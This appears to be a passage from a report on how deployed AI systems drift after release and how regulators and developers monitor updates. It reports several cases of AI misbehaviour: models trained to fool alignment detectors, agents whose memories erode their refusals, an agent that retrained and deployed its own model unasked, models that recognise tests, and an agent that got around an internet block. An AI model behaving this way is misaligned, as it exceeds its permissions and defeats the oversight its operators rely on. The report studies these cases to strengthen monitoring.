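| After one wrong push | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| After the correction | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| After 50 pushes and corrections | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Every correction repairs half of the damage and hides the rest. Noise makes the problem worse. A noisy detector sometimes gives an aligned model a low reading, and training then raises the bias to avoid such false alarms, even if nothing pushes the model towards misalignment.

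The result changes if fooling the detector also damages the model's useful abilities. When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty on bias to represent this damage, alignment no longer fell to zero. Nobody knows how large the damage is in real models.

The mechanism also requires training to partly reward good detector readings. A company can avoid it by using the detector only to check finished versions. But if the company retrains until a version passes, it still selects for misalignment that the detector misses, as in the simulated population. A detector is more trustworthy if developers respond to a failed check by looking for the cause rather than just trying again.

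### Chances that add up over 150 updates

Neither toy model predicts when a real product would fail, but a simpler calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a company updates its assistant about once a week, or 150 times in three years, and each update independently has a 1% chance of causing a lasting regression in alignment. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 78\%$$

If monitoring catches nine in ten regressions and the company repairs them, the chance of a lasting regression falls to 0.1% per update and the total to $1 - 0.999^{150} \approx 14\%$. To get the total below 5%, monitoring would have to catch about 97%. The 1% is only an assumption, and one lasting regression could be minor, so this is a much weaker claim than the alignment drift hypothesis. Still, the calculation shows that a risk that seems acceptable for one update may be unacceptable over three years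 of updates.

Real updates are unlikely to be independent. One update may weaken a safeguard that would have contained a fault in the next, and a later retraining may happen to undo an earlier regression. Risk also varies with the kind of change, so the same total risk could come mostly from a few large retraining runs.

Monitoring failures are probably even more closely linked, because companies tend to run the same tests after every update. In Kaplan's preliminary run, an overall score across seven dimensions of alignment didn't change, even though the model had clearly shifted on two of them. A company that tracked only the overall score could miss such a change every time.

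Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company's tests catch every regression and a 10% chance that they catch none. The chance of missing at least one regression in three years is then about 8%, compared with 14% if misses were independent. But a company that missed any would miss about two on average, rather than about one, and running the same tests again would not find them.

Small shifts can accumulate as well. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many fine-tuned models with their originals. In many categories, the average shift was towards misalignment, but the standard deviation was larger than the average, so some models improved. If one model went through $n$ such shifts independently, each with average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the total shift would have average $nm$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{n}$. With $s = 3m$,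 the standard deviation is larger than the average total for the first few updates, but after 150 updates the average total is four times the standard deviation. However, the paper's data come from separate models rather than successive updates to one. A company that corrects shifts as they appear would also stop the total from growing.

### Agents that change between releases

A count of 150 includes only the updates that the company makes. An agent with a memory can also change after every task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of programming problems three times and save lessons from its experience. Its weights did not change, but with these lessons in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, and attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time, up from 0.6%.

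In another experiment, a simulated customer service agent behaved stably for dozens of rounds and then suddenly got much worse at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. Shao and colleagues tested it with only ten questions every ten rounds, so the timing is approximate. By contrast, models that trained on their own outputs gradually became less safe. A company that checks for a slow downward trend might therefore catch the gradual decline but miss the sudden one. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references raised its refusal rate to only 66.9%, well below the original rate.

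Other researchers describe similar routes. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) covers agents that break a rule, gain from it and remember the gain, and groups in which agents copy a successful rule-breaker. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies repeated summarising as a cause, since each summary can lose detail. If a note says that a user approved payments "for this month only" and each rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping those words, the words have a 36% chance of surviving 20 rewrites.

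According to *DriftGuard* (2026), features of a memory's content do not reliably show whether it changed an agent's behaviour, because a suspicious note may have no effect and an innocent-looking one may have a large one. The direct test is to neutralise one memory at a time, repeat the task and compare the results. An agent that retrieves 20 memories would need 20 extra runs, which is too slow to do during every task.

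### Goal drift during long tasks

Researchers have also measured whether agents stick to a goal during a task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set the goal of maximising profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging the models to put the environment first. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from the profit goal, but the newer models hardly did.

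The researchers then gave the newer models a record of 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued to drift. Across the fund experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. Most of the models recovered better in a second simulation, where they ranked patients in an emergency room, so the effect depends on the setting. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

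The finding matters for upgrades because a company that replaces the model behind an agent usually wants to keep the agent's notes and work in progress, and the new model may then continue the old one's mistakes. Testing the new model with an empty history would not reveal this.

Drift doesn't always lead towards what most people would call misalignment. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents standing instructions and 12 tasks in random order. They placed comments in the code that argued against the instructions. When the instructions told GPT-5 mini to put speed before a security check, its violation rate rose from almost zero to 100% by the ninth task. It rarely broke instructions that favoured security. Grok Code Fast 1, however, sometimes moved away from protecting privacy.

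Adding the security check was a failure by the standard of the system prompt, though some developers would welcome it. The drift also doesn't look like random scattering, since GPT-5 mini moved towards values that its training had probably encouraged. Attackers could exploit this by planting a false security warning in the code to make an agent ignore legitimate instructions.

An agent may even update the weights. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes an experiment in which one model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The researchers asked the agent to fix the application's wrong answers. Although nobody had told it to train anything, it fine-tuned the shared model and deployed the new version for both the application and future copies of itself. Irregular also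 showed that such an update could remove a refusal the model had learned. The researchers had given the agent access to the weights and training tools, and it was less likely to choose retraining when the application had an obvious fix. Still, an owner who counted only planned updates would have missed this one.

### When a test result expires

Safety testers usually assume that the system they test is the one people will use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues that this assumption fails under continual learning, where a model's weights change while it serves users. Its example is a coding assistant whose users object when it refuses a request. Many of them have legitimate reasons, so the assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies people, and it refuses less and less even though no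 one has attacked it. After six months, the results of its release test no longer describe the model in use.

Oxford AIGI wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the leading models. It treated memory as a separate and easier case, because someone can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Memory is easier to repair, but the results of Shao and colleagues suggest that it can invalidate a test as thoroughly as changes to the weights can. Testers would need to examine the model together with its accumulated memories, which will differ between customers' agents.

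Testing more often helps, but a model that learns from its interactions may also learn from the tests, and become better at passing them without becoming safer. Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a system may move from its tested state and requiring a new evaluation when it crosses the limit. To set this limit, developers need to know how much their measurements vary when the model has not changed. Kaplan measures this variation by comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. But a limit based on one permanent set of questions would be the kind of fixed measure that is unreliable under the alignment drift hypothesis.

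## Rules for changing a system after approval: the FDA and the EU

Oxford AIGI proposes a new evaluation whenever a system has moved too far from its tested state, but doesn't say who decides what is too far. For medical devices in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides, and it can agree to some changes years before anyone makes them. The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea for a much wider range of systems, but most of the relevant rules don't apply yet.

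### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer generally has to go back to the FDA if a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily meet the second condition, so a company that retrained every quarter might need four new submissions a year. According to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025), Congress created an alternative in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets a manufacturer describe future changes when it first applies. If the FDA authorises them along with the device, the manufacturer can make them later without applying again.

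This description is called a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides it into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether all devices will get the same version.
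- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these three parts. It is only advice, but manufacturers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. A device that departs from its plan generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

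The FDA wants plans to contain a small number of specific, testable changes that stay within the device's intended use. It will consider automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these can go. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

### An allowed update and a disallowed one

One of the FDA's invented examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but the original sensitivity might be 90% and the margin two percentage points.

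In the allowed update, the manufacturer retrains the model and tests it as the protocol requires. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users, records the change and releases it.

In the disallowed update, the retrained model performs as well as before and can now also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add this to the device's stated uses, which requires a new submission because the plan included no method for testing predictions. Prediction might well help patients, but nurses may need to respond differently to a forecast than to an alarm about someone who is already unstable.

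In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but also needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. This strictness seems justified, since how good Epic's sepsis model looked depended heavily on whether sepsis was identified by billing codes or a clinical definition.

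Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been through an update of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The developers also had to keep test patients separate from training patients and confirm that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups.

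### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found predetermined change control plans for 28 of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

A count of plans doesn't show how many manufacturers have used them, or what happened to patients afterwards. The FDA's guidance includes questions about monitoring, such as how the manufacturer will respond to unexpected problems and whether it has criteria for a rollback, but these are prompts rather than fixed requirements. *From Bench to Bedside* describes a separate 2025 FDA draft that covers monitoring plans for detecting data drift, which affected several of the hospital models.

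Outsiders would also struggle to check how an update affects different groups of patients. Only 77 of the 168 public device summaries gave any information on patients' sex, race or ethnicity. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the original device worked equally well for women and men, let alone whether an update changed that.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before release, which checks them against requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. High-risk systems include those for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and many systems in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices (Annex I). Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

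Under the EU definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation*, a change after release is substantial if the provider, usually the developer, did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a new operating system or software architecture as changes that may affect compliance. Automatic changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them.

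Planning therefore matters as much in Europe as in the United States, but the plan may get less scrutiny. The FDA reviews every plan itself. In the EU, an independent body assesses high-risk medical devices, but for most uses in Annex III the provider does its own assessment, which gives it a reason to plan broadly. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls the scope of the initial assessment a "strategic choice". The paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and the project had support or input from Apple and Microsoft, among others.

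CERRE tries the definition on a retailer's software for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. Several smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its performance across demographic groups.
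- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

Changing one AI system can alter how another behaves, and no definition of substantial modification based on single systems can solve this problem. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how sensitive its alarms are after surgery. Suppose the second system monitors patients more closely if their risk is above 8%. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, and a patient's estimate falls from 10% to a more accurate 7%. The second system now applies looser alarm limits to that patient, although nobody has changed it or tested it with the new scores. Neither system has had a substantial modification. Sculley and colleagues warned about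 a similar problem, where one program depends on another's output and the owners of the program producing that output don't know.

Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the guidelines were still in preparation.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of this. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

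| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Main duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk products in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's articles on new assessments, monitoring and incident reports were not postponed, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that determines which systems are high-risk was postponed, and until it applies, those articles probably have little practical effect.

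Medical devices may end up subject to fewer requirements under the Act than other high-risk systems. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it can then limit the Act's overlapping requirements.

The rules also exempt high-risk systems released before the relevant date until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This spares providers from redoing old paperwork, but it also gives them a reason to leave old systems unchanged, which is the first of Parnas's two causes of ageing. Recalibrating a hospital model is probably not a significant design change, but a cautious provider might still put it off.

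The new ban on intimate images includes a duty to maintain safeguards. It covers systems made to produce such images, and any system that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct observed or reported misuse. xAI's restrictions on Grok worked mainly on its public account. A company in that position would now have to show that its safeguards were adequate everywhere it offered the system.

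### Monitoring and serious incidents

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and to use those data to check that the system still complies. Where relevant, they must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems, which might reveal the hospital's alarm problem. The provider's plan for this monitoring forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the plan, with a template.

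Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out, the provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest date depends on the incident:

| Incident | Deadline after the provider learns of it |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
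| Death | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not investigate by altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. An engineer who deletes suspicious lines from a live prompt to see what happens could break this rule, so it is safer to preserve the faulty version and experiment on a copy.

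For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own system for reporting harm to health. The European Commission announced draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 (*AI Act*, 2025).

These deadlines start only when the provider learns of an incident, so they will do little for people who use chatbots at home unless the provider's monitoring includes a way to find out what happened to them.

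### General-purpose models and the fine-tuning threshold

The EU AI Act does not automatically class chatbots such as ChatGPT as high-risk, but it sets separate rules for the models behind them. A provider of a general-purpose model must keep the model's technical documentation up to date and give companies that build on the model the information they need. If the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

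A voluntary code of practice gives more detailed rules. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each such model, and must update it when something seriously undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Further training can do this, but so can new tools or a change in how people use the model, even if the weights stay the same. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

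Someone who fine-tunes another company's model can become a provider too. In 2025 the Commission set an indicative threshold, which is that the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Very few companies will reach it. The computation needed to train a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens (words or parts of words) is roughly $6ND$. Suppose the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, and a company fine-tunes all its weights on 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. The ratio is

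$$\frac{6N \times 5\times10^{6}}{6N \times 15\times10^{12}} \approx \frac{1}{3{,}000{,}000}$$

The company would need a million times as much data to reach the threshold. Yet Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a reasonable guide to whether it has made a model substantially more capable, but a very poor guide to whether it has damaged the model's alignment. A low threshold, however, would require thousands of small firms to document models they barely understand.

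The rules on high-risk systems partly fill this gap, because they have no computation threshold. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it doesn't change the model's weights. CERRE considers the case less clear when staff start using a general assistant to compare candidates.

### One patch to a medical chatbot

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in 2029 that tells adults recovering from heart surgery whether a symptom needs urgent care. It runs on another company's language model, and both the FDA and the EU treat it as a medical device. A chatbot that gave only general health information might not fall under either set of rules. The approved plan lets the company retrain the chatbot on new conversations if it still recognises at least 95% of urgent cases in a fixed test. The company then discovers that the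 chatbot misses breathlessness when patients describe it as being "puffed out".

| Possible repair | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on 5,000 new conversations and pass the test with 96% | No new submission | Not a substantial modification |
| The same retraining, but with a score of 93% | Not allowed under the plan; probably needs a new submission | Outside the plan; needs a new assessment if it affects compliance |
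| Add a prompt instruction, not in the plan, to treat all breathing trouble as urgent | Needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Needs a new assessment if it affects compliance |
| Replace the underlying model, which the plan does not mention | Probably needs a new submission | Probably needs a new assessment, though CERRE treats such cases as uncertain |
| Extend the chatbot to children | Needs a new submission | Needs a new assessment, because the intended purpose changes |

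The prompt instruction is the fastest fix, but its legal status is among the least certain. The instruction could prevent a death this week, though it could also send many healthy people to hospital. A rollback wouldn't help because the earlier version has the same fault. The company could have avoided this dilemma by including emergency prompt edits in its plan, with a short test for each.

In the first row's example, the retrained chatbot could become more likely to recommend drug doses and still pass if the plan tests only urgent cases.

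### Faster repair and changes that add up

The best argument for flexible rules is that delay can also hurt people. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran one day late, although regulation did not cause that delay. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. A company that has to wait months for permission may also save up its changes and release them together, which makes a fault harder to trace.

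On the other side, *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. How far it can diverge depends on what the manufacturer compares each update with. Let the original sensitivity be $s_0$ and let every update lose up to $m$ points. After $n$ updates, the worst permitted sensitivity is

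$$s_0 - nm \ \text{ (compared with the previous version)} \qquad s_0 - m \ \text{ (compared with the original)}$$

If a system starts with a sensitivity of 90% and each update may score up to two points below the previous version, ten updates could lower sensitivity to 70%. If each update is compared with the original instead, sensitivity could fall only to 88%. The FDA's patient monitor example uses the original for comparison. Updates to Fibresolve had to meet the original's overall targets, but their results for subgroups were compared with the previous version's. This makes no difference for the first update, but over many updates it could allow performance to decline slowly in one group of patients.

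Many new devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older one. The FDA requires this comparison to use the older device as it was before any changes under its plan, so that a competitor can't start from a version that has already drifted from the one the FDA reviewed. The changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

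The EU's definition refers to "a change", in the singular. A provider might make twenty unplanned changes, none of which affects compliance by itself, and end up with a system that no longer complies. Monitoring under Article 72 should reveal this eventually. It would be better if the Commission told providers in its guidelines to compare the current system with the one that passed the assessment, rather than judge each change separately.

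### When the original maintainer has gone

If an engineer leaves, the legal duties stay with the company. Both sets of rules require the company to document its changes, so the engineer's successor has a record to read. If another company substantially modifies a high-risk system, that company becomes the provider under the AI Act, and the original provider is no longer responsible for the modified system. The European Parliament and Council strengthened the handover requirements in 2026, and the original provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Naur would still expect something to be missing, but a list of known failures is among the most useful things a departing maintainer can leave.

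The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Model developers may well include this restriction in their standard terms, and a company that ignored it would have to work out the system's failure modes itself.

The law covers less when a provider goes bankrupt. EU countries must arrange for the provider's documentation to remain available to the authorities, and a hospital that can't reach the provider after a serious incident must report the incident to the authorities itself. But the authorities don't take over the retraining. In the United States, the change plan depends on the manufacturer's own quality system, so a hospital probably couldn't make the planned updates either. The hospital can keep using a model that nobody maintains, find a company willing to take on the full duties of a provider or manufacturer, or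 retire the system.

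## Monitoring and upkeep practices compared

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but specialists haven't settled how to do that well. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on the subject with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) concludes that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still at an early stage.

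One scheme divides monitoring into six kinds, which check whether a system works as intended, runs consistently across its servers, suits the people who use it, resists attacks, complies with rules and benefits society. A single fault can involve more than one kind. In 2025, for example, server bugs at Anthropic made the answers users received worse.

### Repeated tests

A developer runs the same set of prompts, with the same rules for judging the answers, on each new version and compares the scores with the previous version's. Anthropic did this for a model it released in September 2026 as Claude Fable 5.1 and, with more permissive safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's results on the company's standard safety tests as mixed compared with those of Claude Mythos 5. A developer that learns before release where a new version does worse can still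 decide what to repair.

Test suites miss whatever nobody thought to include, such as flattery in GPT-4o's case or an hour's break in Claude Code's. Developers can narrow this gap by turning observed failures into tests. OpenAI did so after a model built for long tasks caused incidents in staff use. It paused staff access, wrote tests based on the failures, and found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. OpenAI also changed the model's training and monitoring, so the tests may explain only part of the improvement.

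Replaying recorded work is another way to get realistic tests. OpenAI replays its staff's Codex sessions to see how a new model tends to behave in them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes this practice, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes that publication in detail. The sessions stay up to date as long as OpenAI keeps adding new ones, but its programmers are not typical users.

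Models that recognise tests weaken all such evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, offers no guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $r$ of ordinary tasks, recognises a share $k$ of tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate is then

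$$(1-k)\,r$$

If $r$ stays at 2% while an update raises $k$ from 50% to 90%, the measured rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. The company would record a fivefold improvement, though users would notice no difference. This calculation is simplified, since some real models misbehave even when they suspect a test. Still, a falling score alone no longer shows that a model has improved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

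Oxford AIGI suggests also checking a model's internal mechanisms. If researchers knew which parts of a network produce refusals, they could check after each update that those parts still worked, without sampling thousands of prompts. But existing methods describe a network at one moment, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to follow a mechanism through training.

### Staged release and rollback

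OpenAI reviews a model and its safeguards before moving it from research to staff use, and again before public release. During staff use, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI treats as a major change in risk. For its most capable models, OpenAI goes back over the alerts from staff use before public release.

When a company releases an update to the public in stages, the size of the first group should depend on how rare the harm it wants to catch is. If an update causes a harmful answer in one conversation in 10,000, about 30,000 conversations give a 95% chance that at least one occurs. If the company relies on complaints to learn of the harm, and one affected user in 50 complains, it needs about 1.5 million conversations for the same chance of receiving at least one complaint.

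Rollback restores a model's earlier weights but doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending emails or saving notes. A fast response therefore matters more for agents than for chatbots. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI got around a block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system also now stops a job automatically if it detects internet access, which is probably more important because it doesn't depend on how quickly people decide.

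### Analysis of real use

People's conversations with a chatbot are the best evidence of how it behaves, but they are private, so developers have a model read them. The model flags certain kinds of conversations or ag actions, and staff review a small part of what it flags. OpenAI monitors nearly all use of its most advanced models this way, and all internal use in which a model has tools. After public release, AI agents and human reviewers also look for misuse across several accounts, which can reveal a plan that no single conversation would.

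Automatic reading protects privacy but makes mistakes harder to find. If a classifier's count of flattering replies doubles, engineers need to see some of the conversations to know whether the model or the classifier has changed. Users who agree to share the conversation when they complain can help, though they may not be typical.

Searches can also fail because someone picked the wrong records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude broke into real systems during tests it had been told were simulations. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it was collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, when it noticed a set the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

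Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Most of the transcripts seem to have come from training and testing, where customers' privacy does not restrict such searches.

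Monitoring can't cover use that nobody records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes platforms on which about 50,000 people, mostly hired through outside vendors, gave feedback on Claude. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging of flagged conversations on these platforms. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all of them came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test Claude. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind.

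Monitoring may also become less effective as models change. Monitors often read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitors depend on in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A company that keeps the same monitor for three years may therefore catch a smaller share of misbehaviour each year, and its count of alerts could fall for that reason alone.

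### User reports and incident records

User reports can reveal faults that nobody predicted, and they exposed Grok's strange answers in May 2025 and the decline of Claude Code in 2026. They are least useful when users like the fault or can't see it. Rao and colleagues at NIST also list the burden on users as an open question, since a person who has to fill in a form after each bad answer soon stops reporting.

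Outsiders sometimes notice problems that a company's own monitoring misses. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from a tip that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic closed the route the same day.

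Incident records let people learn from events they weren't there for. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed that AI developers prepare for incidents after release much as security teams do. OpenAI now investigates failures of its safeguards even if they did no harm. Any employee can propose that the company make an incident public, and if people disagree, an internal safety group decides.

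Records help only if people use them. xAI publicly explained what had gone wrong with Grok in May, but had a worse failure in July. Records also help less when they stay inside one company, and the NIST workshops named poor sharing of incident information as a general problem. Anthropic says it disclosed its missing filters partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. But it left another incident out of its public report entirely. Claude, which Anthropic had asked to review a draft, judged that incident to be among the most informative about the model's alignment and thought the company could have published an abstract version.

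Oxford AIGI proposes logging what a model learns after release. If the log also covered changes to prompts, the product layer and servers, an engineer could use it with incident records to see what had changed just before each complaint.

### Measuring changes from outside

Customers can't see a company's logs, but they can check a model for changes by sending it the same questions at different times. The best-known example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

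Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined the data and objected that the study had confused a change of behaviour with a loss of ability. All the numbers in the maths test were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither could tell which numbers were prime. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the coding test counted such code as broken. Most of the June programs ran without the marks.

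The objection is right about ability, but the change the study found still mattered to customers. If a business had passed GPT-4's code straight to another program, that program would have failed in June, however good the code was. People measuring a system from outside should therefore first establish that something has changed, and only then ask whether the change is a loss.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024) developed a method for the first step in *Model Equality Testing*. A tester collects several answers to each prompt from a reference model, and several from the service under test. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two reference answers to a prompt, $y$ and $y'$ two answers from the service, and $k$ a score for how similar two texts are. The difference between the two sources is

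$$E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2\,E[k(x,y)]$$

If answers from the same source have an average similarity of 0.60 and answers from different sources 0.50, the result is $0.60 + 0.60 - 1.00 = 0.20$. The result is about zero if the sources are identical. The tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and repeats the calculation to find out how large a value chance could produce. Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models in 2024, and 11 gave answers measurably different from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

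A customer can use the same test on a closed model by saving answers today and comparing them with next month's. The test needs no answer key or judge. But it can't distinguish a harmless change of style from a loss of honesty, and it will probably miss a change that affects one answer in 10,000. It also works better through an API than in a chat product, where memory and personal settings alter the answers.

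### Fixed model versions

Many providers let customers stay on a dated version of a model after newer ones come out. This protects customers from surprise changes to the weights and gives them time to test a new version on their own work, which the provider's tests may not cover.

Pinning a model version doesn't keep everything constant. Server bugs can make the answers worse, the provider may change the filters around the model, and the customer's own inputs will change over time.

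Fixing a version also postpones change, so a customer who has to move after two years on one version takes on many updates at once. If the new version handles complaints badly, the customer can't easily tell which update was responsible, or whether its own prompts had come to depend on some behavior of the old one. Moving every few months would require more testing, but each move would be easier to understand.

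### Scheduled reassessment

A company can also reconsider the whole system at regular intervals. Anthropic publishes system cards when it releases models, and in February 2026 it added risk reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months. These reports cover how its models' abilities, the possible threats and its safeguards fit together, including for models that only its staff use.

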